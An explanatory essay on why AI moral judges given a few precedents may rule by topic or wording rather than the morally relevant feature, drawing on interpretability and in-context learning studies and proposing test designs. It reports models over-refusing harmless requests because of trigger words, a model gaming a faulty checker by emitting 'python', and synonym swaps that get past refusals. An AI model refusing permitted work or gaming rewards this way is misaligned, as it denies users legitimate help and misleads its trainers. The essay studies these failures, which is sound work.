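Suppose the word "wrong" after P1 and P2 stores the key "medical", and "acceptable" after P3 and P4 stores "not medical". Case A is medical, so the readers collect "wrong". If the keys are instead "no consent" and "consent", case A matches P3 and P4, and the readers collect "acceptable". The lookup works equally well with either set of keys. The idea that judges with precedents use such a lookup is a hypothesis, and no experiment described here tested it.

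The key could also be a mixture of topic and consent. In these models, one direction in the space of internal vectors is enough to separate two classes, and a direction that separates P1 and P2 from P3 and P4 might reflect both features. Case A would then partly resemble both pairs, and a slight rewording could change the verdict.

What the model already represents also limits which properties it can use as keys. Gao and Gao found that some properties, such as a word's third letter, never became usable keys however many examples the prompt contained. The model did not represent these properties in a simple, linear form at the final arrow. When the researchers wrote a class signal into the model by hand, accuracy on a task of this kind rose from 50% to 71%. The link between representation and failure is only a correlation, but it suggests one reason a model might match cases by topic. The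 model may represent clearly that P1 is medical but less clearly that the celebrity never agreed, because P1 leaves the reader to infer that.

Verdict words have meanings too, unlike "foo" and "bar". To measure the effect, Gao and Gao ran the same prompts with natural labels such as "animal" and "food", and again with those labels exchanged. If $M_n$ is the margin with natural labels and $M_x$ the margin with exchanged ones, then

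$$R=\frac{M_n+M_x}{2},\qquad P=\frac{M_n-M_x}{2}$$

where $R$ is the part of the margin that follows the examples and $P$ the part that follows the meaning of the words. In Qwen the two margins were 5.40 and 0.35 nats, so $R$ was about 2.87 and $P$ about 2.52. Nearly half of the preference for the right answer came from what the label words meant, and this part ran largely outside the lookup. The ratio $P/R$ fell from 1.03 in a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters to 0.73 in one with 8 billion. In an instruction-tuned version of the 4-billion model both parts were about 2.5 times larger, and the ratio hardly changed.

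Both influences would presumably affect a judge choosing between "wrong" and "acceptable". If the judge matched case A to the precedents by topic, the precedents would push it toward "wrong", while the ordinary meaning of the two words would push it toward "acceptable". The verdict would then depend on which influence was stronger, so a correct verdict would not prove that the judge had understood the precedents.

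These experiments differ considerably from a working judge's task. They test two-class labelling of short sentences, mostly in base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, and the model answers immediately. A judge usually has written principles, longer cases and often room to reason in writing, where it could explicitly compare the nurse's motives in A and P1. We can't tell from the circuit whether such reasoning would correct a poor match or merely justify it.

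### What models prefer when the examples leave the rule open

A small set of cases often fits several rules, so a judge's verdict can depend on which rule the model tends to apply. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman et al., 2023) measured these tendencies. In one test, every example labeled 1 was a positive film review and every example labeled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the labels could stand for either sentiment or topic. The researchers then tested models on reviews where the two rules disagree, such as a positive restaurant review. P1 to P4 have the same design, with A and B as the test items.

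The score for a rule $h$ is the share of test items on which the model's answer $f(x)$ agrees with it:

$$\text{accuracy on } h=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{test}}}\mathbb{1}[f(x)=h(x)]$$

$D_{\text{test}}$ is the set of test items, and the term in the sum is 1 when the answer agrees with the rule and 0 otherwise. Because the two rules disagree on every item, their scores add up to 1. A judge that calls A wrong and B acceptable scores 1 on "medical means wrong" and 0 on "no consent means wrong".

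With sixteen examples in the prompt, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 strongly preferred to label text by sentiment rather than topic. They differed on another task, where the labels could indicate either whether one sentence followed from another or which genre the text came from. The base model followed genre on 88 to 89% of the items, and the instruction-tuned model on only 29 to 40%. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have included similar tasks. If so, a model prefers the rule that its training has made familiar, which could help an AI judge with common moral questions but make it more likely to err on unusual ones.

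In the task closest to moral judgement, the labels could stand either for whether a comment was toxic or for a feature such as the religion, race or gender it mentioned, and neither model showed a clear preference. This was the least reassuring result, because a judge without a clear preference might apply the right rule to one case and judge the next by its topic.

The label words also mattered. When they named the genre, the instruction-tuned model's agreement with the genre rule for government texts and fiction rose from about 29% to 96%. "Wrong" and "acceptable" fit a moral rule better than a topical one, so they might similarly steer a judge away from a rule like "medical means wrong". But strong preferences were hard to correct, and the instruction-tuned model kept sorting reviews by sentiment even when instructions and half of the examples pointed to punctuation.

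Models can also pick up cues that no developer would think of, such as text length. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, arranged the examples so that one label always went with short texts and the other with long ones. Models with up to 8 billion parameters then did worse on texts whose length had gone with the other label, generally once the prompt held about eight examples. On one dataset, an average difference of about three tokens was enough to cause this. Within one family of models, from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, larger models were not consistently better or worse. P1 and P2 have ten words each, and P3 and P4 have eleven, so the rule "ten words means wrong" also fits all four verdicts. Four examples are fewer than this effect usually needed, but a larger collection could have the same flaw without anyone noticing.

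Newer work is mixed on whether scale solves the problem. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compares ambiguous examples with examples that identify the intended relation, on tasks such as matching a country to a sport. Models with 30 and 235 billion parameters were both more accurate with the identifying examples. The gap generally grew as the number of examples rose from two to eight, which suggests that adding more examples is a poor substitute for using informative ones.

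Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, found larger differences between models. They edited film-review sentences to change the sentiment, for instance from "I can say" to "I can't say" that a film is wonderful, and updated the labels to match. Although every example was still correct, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 98.2% to 66.0% when all 32 examples were edited this way. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a model may treat the reversal as part of the rule and apply it to sentences that don't need it. Replacing the examples with unrelated factual sentences did much less harm. The edited examples barely affected the largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models in the study. This is encouraging for stronger judges, although a capable model can more easily ignore misleading examples on a familiar task like sentiment.

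### Does moral judgement have machinery of its own?

If models had separate components for moral questions, a judge might use them to pick out the morally relevant class. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) looked for such components in 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. It used 227 pairs of short phrases that differ in a few words. One pair contrasts comforting a crying child with mocking one. Others involve prudence, etiquette, taste or the quality of evidence, and some just describe good and bad things, such as a harvest. Five people who did not know the intended categories rated the pairs.

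The researchers had already identified ten attention heads in each model that affected answers to moral prompts. On each new pair, they copied one head's output from the better phrase into the run on the worse phrase and recorded the change in the model's evaluation. If $e_{ih}$ is the effect of head $h$ on pair $i$, the head's share is

$$\text{share}_{ih}=\frac{|e_{ih}|}{\sum_{h'}|e_{ih'}|}$$

where the sum runs over all heads in the model. Specifically moral heads would have a larger share on moral pairs than on pairs about etiquette or prudence. But the ratio of the two shares was 1.00 when the prompt ended in "is morally" and 0.90 when it ended in "is". The models used the same heads to evaluate a theft and a rude remark. The heads mattered in other material too. Removing them took away 37 to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios from ETHICS, a set of moral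 test cases, while removing random heads took away 1 to 3%.

Liga and colleagues also examined features, which are patterns that a separate tool extracts from a model's internal vectors. The features they had picked out as moral mostly responded to the word "morally". These features were 70 to 99% as active for a phrase about a harvest as for a moral phrase when both ended in that word, and nearly inactive for moral phrases without it. The tool captured little of the difference between the two phrases in a pair, so better features may exist. Still, if a judge's instructions mention morality, activity in such a feature does not prove that the judge is weighing moral content.

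The models did hold information about the kind of norm involved. When asked what kind of norm a phrase involved, they ranked the annotators' answer highest for 81 to 92% of the prompts. In seven of eight models, interfering with the internal direction associated with moral words weakened the preference for the better moral phrase by 2 to 11%, and affected other preferences less or not at all. This effect is small compared with that of the mechanisms the norms share.

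None of these prompts contained precedents, so applying the results to judges is a hypothesis. A judge may infer from the examples a class as broad as "bad", which would also fit P1 to P4. A judge using that rule would probably clear the nurse in A and condemn the coach in B, but it would only be repeating the model's existing opinion, and the precedents would not help where that opinion was uncertain. The class might even include bad things that are not wrongdoing. In prompts without "morally", the ten heads had the same share for winning or losing a raffle, where nobody's conduct is in question, as for prudence and etiquette. A judge that matched on this kind of badness could match P1 to a case where a doctor, at a patient's request, tells the patient that an illness is incurable, because both cases contain something bad for a patient.

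## Why do small or one-sided case sets teach the wrong rule?

P1 to P4 fit the rule "medical means wrong" as well as they fit the consent rule, and a rule that counts words fits them too. Accidental fits like these are common in small sets, and a short calculation can roughly estimate how many to expect. Adding cases removes them quickly if the cases are a fair mixture. If the people who chose the cases favoured one kind, more cases of that kind don't help.

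### Features that fit by accident

Imagine describing every case by $m$ yes-or-no features that have no bearing on the verdict, such as whether it happens indoors or mentions money. Assume that each feature is present half the time, whatever the verdict, and that chance decides separately for each case. For a feature to be present in every "wrong" case and absent from every "acceptable" one, it has to take one particular value in each of the $n$ cases, which happens with probability $1/2^n$. The opposite pattern is just as likely and sorts the verdicts just as well. The expected number of spurious features, meaning surface features that happen to go with one verdict in the case set, is therefore

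$$m\times\frac{2}{2^{n}}=\frac{m}{2^{n-1}}$$

| Number of cases | Expected spurious features out of 200 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 25 |
| 6 | 6.25 |
| 8 | about 1.6 |
| 12 | about 0.1 |

With four cases, a judge looking for a feature that separates the verdicts can choose from about 25 irrelevant ones as well as the few that matter.

The figure of 200 is arbitrary, since nobody can list every feature of even a short story, but it makes little difference. One extra case is enough to offset a doubling of the number of features, and 25 cases would bring the expected number below 0.1 even with a million features.

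Assuming that features are present half the time overstates the risk of a chance fit in a set like P1 to P4, which has two verdicts of each kind. A feature present in one case in ten has a 1.6% chance of fitting those four verdicts, compared with 12.5% for one present half the time. But the formula counts only perfect fits, and a judge might follow a feature that fits eleven cases out of twelve and treat the other as an exception. Among 200 features, about 1.3 would fit at least eleven of the twelve, on average.

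### Why hand-picked cases are worse

All of this assumes that chance decides which features go with which verdict. But people who write precedents tend to choose memorable cases, and a memorable hospital case is usually a scandal. Hardly anyone would record a case in which a nurse checked a dose and nothing went wrong. Feng and colleagues took many of their seed questions from a legal-advice forum on Reddit, where people presumably post because something has gone wrong or soon might.

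Let $a$ be the share of acceptable conduct among the medical cases that a writer picks. The chance that $k$ medical cases include no acceptable one is

$$(1-a)^k$$

If each medical case the writer picks has a one in two chance of being acceptable, ten cases will all be scandals only 0.1% of the time. If that chance is one in twenty, even twenty cases will all be scandals 36% of the time. If the writer picks only scandals, $a$ is zero and the chance that all the cases are scandals stays at 100% however large $k$ becomes.

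Adding wrong acts from other settings solves only part of the problem. Suppose the developer adds case B, in which a coach posts a player's private messages, with the verdict "wrong". The judge can no longer learn the rule that everything outside medicine is acceptable, but it can still learn that everything medical is wrong. A hundred more cases of prying nurses would fit that rule too, whereas case A alone, with the verdict "acceptable", would contradict it.

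### Which combinations do the cases show?

Medical setting and consent are both yes-or-no features, so they can combine in four ways. P1 to P4 include only two of these combinations, medical without consent and non-medical with consent. Cases A and B have the other two. Each of these missing combinations is a **coverage gap**, a combination of relevant features, or of relevant and surface features, that no precedent in the set has.

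Ten yes-or-no features have $2^{10}=1{,}024$ combinations, so 20 cases can cover at most 2% of them. Each additional feature doubles the number of combinations and halves the share that 20 cases can cover.

Covering every pair of features is much cheaper, because a single case shows one combination for each of the 45 pairs at once. Six cases are enough for ten features:

- Leave all ten features out of the first case.
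- Put each feature into three of the other five cases, with a different three for each feature. There are exactly ten ways to choose three cases from five.

The first case then has neither feature in any pair. Any two different groups of three cases out of five share at least one case, which has both features. Each group also contains a case that the other lacks, so each feature also appears without the other.

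If consent alone decides the verdict, these six cases refute every rule based on a single other listed feature, because each of those features appears both with and without consent. The cases are much less useful when several features interact. A patient's consent normally doesn't count if the nurse obtained it by a threat, but opening the record might still be acceptable if the patient's life depended on it. Consent, threat and emergency have eight possible combinations, and six cases can't cover them all. For some groups of three features, no two of the six cases have the same combination, so whatever the verdicts are, some rule about those three features will fit them.

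Pair coverage also protects only against features on the list. By the earlier formula, about six out of 200 unlisted features would still sort the verdicts in six cases perfectly.

### Varying a case or covering its topics

Feng and colleagues fill gaps by changing one feature of a case at a time. They give GPT-4 a seed case, a feature that the legal experts listed, and a number that sets how many variants to write and how finely they should differ. In the case about the owner of the mobile game company, one feature was what the advertisers do with players' data. With the number set to three, GPT-4 wrote a version in which the advertisers collect no data, one in which they collect it but keep it to themselves, and one in which they share it with the company.

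Most of the story stays the same, so if people want a different answer for one version, the advertisers' conduct is the likely reason. The wording could also be a reason, because GPT-4 changed that too. The owner "runs" the company in the first version, "operates" it in the second and is its "proprietor" in the third. Crowd workers can then edit the versions and rate five possible styles of answer to each, from a refusal to specific advice.

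Changing one feature of a seed case at a time never produces a case in which two features differ from the seed. With ten yes-or-no features, the seed and its ten variants make eleven cases, but they show only three of the four possible combinations for every pair of features. If the seed company has adult players and shares no data, one variant will have child players and another will share data, but no variant will share children's data, which is probably the case a lawyer would worry about most. Starting from several different seeds would fill some of these gaps.

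A different approach is to keep a large pool of examples and choose a few for each new question. Kweon, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning*, choose them so that together they cover the question's topics. The core of their score for an example $d$, given a new question $x$, is

$$r(x,d)=\sum_t \frac{q_t(x)\,c_t(d)}{k_t}$$

where $q_t(x)$ is how much the question needs topic $t$, $c_t(d)$ is how well the example covers it, and $k_t$ is the model's accuracy on that topic without any examples. A small neural network estimates the first two. After each choice, the next example earns credit only for topics that the earlier ones left out. For a question about what to call organisms that mainly eat plants, the method picked an example about carnivores, then one about herbivores, then one about omnivores.

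The method worked better than choosing the most similar texts. With eight examples, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 70.2% of medical exam questions correctly using this method, compared with 67.9% when the examples were chosen by similarity. Kweon and colleagues tested the method on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but not on moral cases.

For a moral judge, covering the topics of a case is not enough, because the examples may all have the same verdict. The examples' labels affect the score only through $k_t$, so the score does not favour choosing two examples on the same topic with opposite verdicts. If every medical case in the pool is a scandal, the method could cover nurses, records and doses thoroughly for case A and still return eight scandals. It would do better if its list of topics included "permission". Feng and colleagues'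 variants stay within one story, so they can show the same topic receiving different judgements.

### Refusals triggered by wording

Safety training provides a well-documented example of a one-sided case set. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and if a word such as "kill" appears mostly in those requests, a model can learn to refuse requests that contain the word, even harmless ones.

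*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless requests that use the vocabulary of harmful ones, and 200 harmful requests for comparison. One harmless request asks how to "kill a Python process", which means stopping a running program, and its harmful counterpart replaces the process with a person. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the harmless requests outright when run with its original system prompt. It mistook a question about buying a can of Coke for a request for drugs. Röttger and colleagues attributed the refusals to "lexical overfitting". They suspected that "killing" had rarely appeared in a harmless sense in the safety training data, but couldn't check because Meta hadn't published it.

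Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) produced the effect deliberately in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. A request for help with a fake testimonial video also contains harmless parts, such as "can you help me" and "create a video". If every training request ends in a refusal, a model can learn to refuse in response to those parts as well. The team had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from each training request. A version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests before the training and all of them after training on harmful requests alone. When harmless requests carried 80% of the weight in training, it still refused 71%, and this fell to 45% for the versions least similar to the originals.

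The choice of harmless requests mattered more than their number. When the harmless training data was about 22,000 general-purpose instructions, the model refused 96% of a set of school maths problems. When it was 248 harmless requests derived from the harmful ones, the model refused 1%. (A keyword search for phrases like "Sorry, I cannot" counted the refusals.) The model also failed to refuse more of the harmful requests, 8.0% in one test, up from 1.4%. Still, the result fits the reasoning about hand-picked cases, where only an acceptable case with the suspicious feature can show that the feature alone doesn't make a case unacceptable.

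Newer models rarely refuse the harmless requests in XSTest. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six commercial models in August 2026 and found that they refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of these requests. The same six refused between 15.2% and 45.2% of the requests in FalseReject, a newer set of requests that look harmful but aren't. Developers seem to have dealt with the familiar examples more thoroughly than with the general tendency to refuse requests that look harmful. However, the newer requests may also be closer to harmful ones, which would make some refusals defensible.

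*SSP-Bench* (2026) uses newly generated questions, which models can't have seen in training. On average, models refused 16.3% of its harmless questions on hate and discrimination and 13.3% of those on sensitive history and politics, but only 3.3% of those on illegal activities and 2.5% of those on unethical behaviour. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family refused almost everything harmful but answered only 78 to 84% of the harmless questions. The differences between categories suggest that topic affects refusals, unless the harmless questions in some categories were harder to tell from harmful ones.

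Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, tested the effect of single words on eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They took harmless requests that a model refused and replaced one suspicious word with a synonym without harmful associations. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a neutral word changed the rate by at most 2 points.

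They also guessed 24 words that might reassure a model when added to a request, including words from education, professional work and fiction. No group of these words reliably lowered refusals, but words for a style of writing, such as "poetic" and "whimsical", did. Balancing a set of precedents by intuition may therefore be hard, since the cues that influence a model may not be the ones a person would think of.

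A gap in a judge's precedents is easier to correct than the habits these models learned in training, but the developer has to notice the gap first.

### What the error does as a training signal

When a judge's verdicts train another model, the pattern of the judge's mistakes matters more than their number. Suppose a judge labels 10,000 cases, 500 of each of 20 types, and gets 5% wrong. If the mistakes fall at random, each type has about 25 wrong labels and 475 right ones, so a model that learns the most common verdict for each type will learn the right one. Even if a type had only 25 labels in total, the chance that most of them were wrong would be less than one in a billion.

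Suppose the judge mislabels every medical case with consent and gets everything else right. It again makes 500 mistakes, but now they are all in one type of case. That type has no correct labels to offset them, so the new model learns that a nurse who opens a record at the patient's request does wrong. An auditor who checks a random sample and only counts mistakes will find the judge about 95% accurate either way.

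Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards and use a quantity that makes the difference precise. If $\rho^+$ is the chance that a bad answer earns the reward and $\rho^-$ the chance that a good one misses it, then

$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

measures the strength of the training signal. Training moves in the right direction when $J$ is positive, in the wrong direction when it is negative, and nowhere when it is zero. With 5% random mistakes of each kind, $J$ is 0.9 for every type of case. With the mistakes concentrated, it is 1 for nineteen types and -1 for the twentieth. The average is 0.9 in both situations.

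Experiments confirm that training can tolerate a lot of random error. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model to write code and randomly reversed some of its test results. Reversing up to 20% of them lowered performance by about one percentage point or less on average, though the margin of uncertainty was larger than that. The reversals changed each time a problem came up, so they did not imitate a checker that keeps making the same mistakes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that the usual trend persisted when noise had changed about a third of the preference labels.

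According to Gupta and Joshi, random error mostly slows learning, but it can also lower the final accuracy when the training budget is fixed, and one Llama model collapsed when 30% of the questions had reversed rewards.

Systematic mistakes can be far worse. In one experiment in the survey, a faulty checker for arithmetic rewarded wrong answers that contained the word "python". The model learned to produce the word, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. A model can exploit this kind of mistake because it controls its own answers. Gupta and Joshi find that mistakes tied to the question, which the model can't control, tend to reduce accuracy gradually or stay contained. The error about medical consent depends on whether a user asks about a hospital, so it would probably damage only one type of verdict. But if the judge also cleared any conduct described as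 "with permission", as in P3, the new model could learn to add the phrase.

Which labels are wrong matters too. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models (also called preference models) on pairs of answers with some labels swapped. Swapping 10% at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs whose answers were closest in quality nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping them on the 30% with the clearest difference left it largely intact. This is worrying for precedents, because developers want them most for close cases.

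*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a reward model is likely to learn mistakes that depend on the prompt and consistently lean in the same direction. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which studies training strong models with weaker supervisors, raises the related question of how easily the strong model can imitate its supervisor's mistakes. A mistaken rule like "medical means wrong" is presumably very easy to imitate. However, none of these experiments concentrated wrong labels in one type of moral case, so it is unknown how much damage that would do.

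### When is a surface cue good enough?

One could object that it is reasonable for a judge to rely on a surface cue that usually goes with the verdict. If nearly all the medical cases it sees are scandals, the rule "medical means wrong" will seldom fail. It may also be hard to tell from a vague description whether people consented.

The objection is sound up to a point, which one can calculate. Let $p$ be the share of medical cases in which consent is missing, and $e$ the rate at which a judge that looks for consent misreads it. Assume that consent decides the verdict. On medical cases the cue is right with frequency $p$ and the careful judge with frequency $1-e$, so the cue is the better guide only while

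$$p>1-e$$

If 95% of the cases lack consent and the careful judge misreads one in ten, a judge who follows the cue is right 95% of the time, compared with 90% for the careful judge. If only 60% of the cases lack consent, following the cue is right just 60% of the time, while the careful judge is still right 90% of the time. When the patient's request is stated plainly, as in A, a capable judge hardly ever misreads the case, so the cue offers almost no advantage.

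The relevant $p$ is the one among the new cases. In a collection of scandals $p$ may be 100%, but it is lower in a hospital, where staff open records all day to treat people. A judge that takes $p$ from its precedents gets a value that reflects which cases people thought worth recording.

The cue also fails when people choose their words to get past the judge. Röttger and colleagues think it reasonable to accept some false refusals if they make a model much safer on harmful requests. But the experiments on single words suggest that this protection is easy to get around. In about two thirds of a set of harmful requests, Zhang and colleagues could replace the most suspicious word with one that kept the meaning and had no harmful association. These replacements lowered refusals by 8 to 23 points, although the replies became only slightly more harmful.

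Training an assistant on the judge's verdicts can also change $p$. Suppose the judge rates the assistant's plans for handling records, and most of the early medical plans ignore consent. As the assistant learns to avoid such plans, the patient has consented in a growing share of its medical plans. A judge that still goes by the topic will mark those plans as wrong too.

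## How can a test tell analogy from similar wording?

A judge that goes by topic and a judge that checks for consent will both condemn a prying nurse, so a test consisting only of hospital scandals can't distinguish them. The test needs cases like A and B, where surface resemblance and moral relevance lead to different verdicts, and enough comparisons to rule out other reasons for the judge's answers.

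### Four kinds of case

The basic design tests one precedent on four kinds of cases: those that resemble it on the surface, share its relevant features, do both, or do neither. The researcher writes many cases of each kind and records how often the judge adopts the precedent's verdict. The table gives an example of each kind and invented rates for P1, the precedent about the nurse who opened a celebrity's record out of curiosity.

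| | Shares P1's relevant features | Lacks them |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like P1 | A receptionist opens a neighbour's medical record out of curiosity: 0.95 | Case A, a nurse opens a patient's record at the patient's request: 0.60 |
| Looks different | A house-sitter reads the owner's diary out of curiosity: 0.55 | A driver parks across two spaces: 0.20 |

The surface effect is the average difference that resemblance makes, and the relevance effect is the average difference that the shared features make:

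$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{surface effect}&=\frac{(0.95-0.55)+(0.60-0.20)}{2}=0.40\\
\text{relevance effect}&=\frac{(0.95-0.60)+(0.55-0.20)}{2}=0.35
\end{aligned}
$$

This judge responds to the relevant features, but surface resemblance affects it slightly more. A judge that applied P1 perfectly would have a surface effect of 0 and a relevance effect of 1, while one that went only by appearance would have a surface effect of 1 and a relevance effect of 0.

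Averages can hide which kind of error a judge makes, so researchers should publish all four rates. Suppose a judge says "wrong" in 95% of near analogies and 20% of the time in each of the other three cells. Both effects are then 0.375. But this judge treats case A the same as the parking case, so it isn't misapplying P1 and only misses far analogies.

The approach is older than language models. Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, examined how surface and structural similarity between an earlier problem and a new one affected people's use of the earlier one. The ARN stories of Sourati and colleagues vary the same two properties independently to test language models.

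### Was it the precedent?

The table counts every "wrong" as if P1 had caused it, but the judge may condemn the driver for taking up two spaces without any help from P1. The simplest control is to ask about the same cases with no precedent in the prompt. Suppose the judge then says "wrong" at rates of 0.90 for the receptionist's cell, 0.05 for A's, 0.50 for the house-sitter's and 0.20 for the driver's. P1 has raised these rates by 0.05, 0.55, 0.05 and 0. The relevance effect of 0.35 came entirely from opinions the judge already held, and the only large change P1 made was to turn the judge against the nurse in A. (The receptionist's rate had little room to rise, so cases on which the judge is nearly certain beforehand are poor tests of a precedent.)

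Reversing the precedent's verdict tests whether the judge uses the verdict or only reacts to the story. Suppose the prompt now labels P1 "acceptable" and the judge still condemns A 45% of the time. Then 40 of the 55 points that P1 added remain, and the verdict accounts for only 15. Reading about a prying nurse seems to have made the judge suspicious of nurses.

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min et al., 2022) found that models kept up to 95% of the gain from examples when the prompt contained only the example texts or only the set of possible labels, in the right format. In other settings, the labels matter a great deal. *Z-ICL* (2022) describes a "copying effect", in which a model tends to repeat the label of an example that closely resembles the new text, whatever that label is. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that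 models copied reliably only when the test text appeared several times among the examples.

Ignoring a reversed verdict may also be reasonable, since a prompt that calls prying acceptable is suspect. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) finds that when a prompt contradicts a model's stored facts, some models fail by falling back on those facts and others by following the prompt blindly. Neutral labels avoid part of this problem. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) tests models with true labels, shuffled labels and arbitrary tokens. A model can use the arbitrary tokens only by learning the pairing from the prompt. The paper also records how often the answer repeats the last example's label, because a judge that copies the most recent verdict can appear to follow precedents.

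An unrelated precedent of equal length can separate the effect of P1's content from the effect of including any decided case. P1 has ten words, and so does "A hiker leaves a bag of rubbish beside a lake", which the prompt would also label "wrong". If this precedent raises the condemnation of A as much as P1 does, P1's resemblance to A isn't the cause. *Contrast Matters* (2026) makes a similar comparison for models trained to use examples. It compares a model's answers when given random examples with its answers when given none, and treats agreement between them as a measure of what the model has stored in its weights.

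### How much is noise?

Language models choose words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In a simulated insider-trading case, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, found that one DeepSeek model broke the rules in 5.3% of runs at temperature 0 and 53.3% at 0.6. A test should therefore run the judge at the temperature it will have in actual use, and repeat each question.

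Libert and colleagues also give a way to subtract chance from differences between versions of a case. If $s^2$ is the variance of the verdict rates across versions, $\bar p$ their mean and $n$ the number of runs per version, the variance left over is

$$\sigma^2=\max\left(0,\; s^2-\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}\right)$$

Suppose a judge answers "wrong" to five paraphrases of A at rates of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The mean is 0.4 and the variance $s^2$ is 0.025. With 100 runs per paraphrase, chance accounts for only 0.0024 of that variance, so the underlying rates do differ, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. With ten runs per paraphrase, chance accounts for 0.024, nearly all of the variance, so the same rates are no evidence that wording matters.

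Repeating one prompt doesn't show how much the results depend on which precedent the researcher picked. Ahmad and colleagues tried five examples on one video dataset, with a single example in each prompt, and the scores ranged from 53% to 71%. The example that looked best raised the score by 16 points over a prompt with none, but the average gain across all five was 6 points and could have been chance. The model that wrote the answers also saw the examples, so not all of this variation comes from the judge. Still, results from a test that uses only P1 may depend more on P1 than on the judge.

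The test also needs many different cases. In the four-cell table, the surface effect minus the relevance effect equals the rate for cases like A minus the rate for far analogies, or 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05. With 100 independent cases in each cell, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 0.14, so the researcher couldn't tell which effect was larger. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 750 cases per cell.

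### Norms the judge cannot already know

An AI judge's training can influence how it rules on nurses and consent, whatever precedent it is given. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) avoided the effect of prior knowledge by using invented norms. A small model joined a debate among other models, which shared their reasoning only if it followed a hidden rule, such as writing "brimble" in place of "because". If it broke the rule, it received "No response." When the newcomer only remembered past debates, it mostly failed to learn the 48 rules tested, even when a stronger model replaced the small one.

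The team then gave the other models habits that nobody enforced, and the newcomers copied these along with the real rule. In one case the rule required a certain symbol, but the description a newcomer's software had learned also listed a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish" as requirements. Newcomers kept copying the habits even when they were explicitly penalized for it. This is similar to the mistake a judge makes when it treats "medical" as part of the reason for a verdict, although the rules here were about the form of a text, not morality.

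To test a moral judge, a researcher could invent a village where people may borrow a tool only if a white cloth hangs on the shed door. One precedent condemns a fisherman who took a net from a shed with a bare door, and another clears a weaver who took a comb from a shed with a cloth. In the new case, a fisherman takes a net from a shed with a cloth, so the wording is closer to the first precedent but the relevant fact matches the second. In half of the runs, the cloth forbids borrowing instead and the precedents' verdicts are reversed, so a prior belief about white cloths can't help the judge in both halves.

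The researcher can also compare results with and without the norm stated in the prompt. Wynn and colleagues avoided stating it because doing so turns the task into following an instruction. But if the surface effect disappears once the norm is stated, the judge could apply the decisive feature and had only failed to find it. Each village case also needs an ordinary counterpart with the same length and structure. *MemoReason* (2026) criticises earlier comparisons of invented and factual questions for lacking such pairs, since the invented questions may have been harder.

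### Changing one word or nearly all of them

The four-cell design compares different stories. A closer comparison changes a single story in two complementary ways.

A minimal pair is two texts that are identical except for one controlled change. "A coach posts a player's private messages without permission" and "A coach posts a player's private messages with permission" differ in one word, and the verdict should change. A judge that compares overall wording will usually miss the difference because the sentences are almost identical.

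But a judge that has only learned to link the phrase "without permission" with "wrong" will pass. Thoroughly rewording the case exposes this: "The person in charge of training put an athlete's confidential texts online and never checked whether the athlete minded." The verdict should stay the same even though almost every word has changed.

Neither test works alone, because a judge that always says "wrong" gives the same verdict for every rewriting, and a judge that reacts to any edit changes its verdict in every minimal pair. The minimal pairs therefore need controls with equally small but irrelevant edits, such as changing the coach's sport. Liga and colleagues used 32 descriptive pairs as controls when they searched for components that affect moral answers.

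A researcher can also design the edit to test a suspected shortcut. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) does this for AI agents that learn from stored examples. If one word always accompanies a particular operation in the examples, a new question can keep the word but require a different operation. Applying the same method to the word "medical" in P1 and P2 produces case A.

### A rule that only compares words

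A judge's errors are easier to interpret beside those of a rule that certainly doesn't understand the cases. A nearest-neighbour rule finds the precedent most similar to the new case and copies its verdict. The simplest measure of similarity is word overlap, the number of words two texts share divided by the number of different words in both together:

$$\text{overlap}(X,Y)=\frac{|X\cap Y|}{|X\cup Y|}$$

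If we leave out small grammatical words such as "a", "to" and "without", and ignore possessive endings, Case A has eight words and P1 has six. They share "nurse", "opens", "medical" and "record", so their overlap is 4/10.

| New case | P1 (wrong) | P2 (wrong) | P3 (acceptable) | P4 (acceptable) | Copied verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: nurse, at the patient's request | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | Wrong |
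| B: coach, without asking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | Acceptable |

The rule gets both cases wrong, with exactly the verdicts of "medical means wrong", and it has no concept of medicine.

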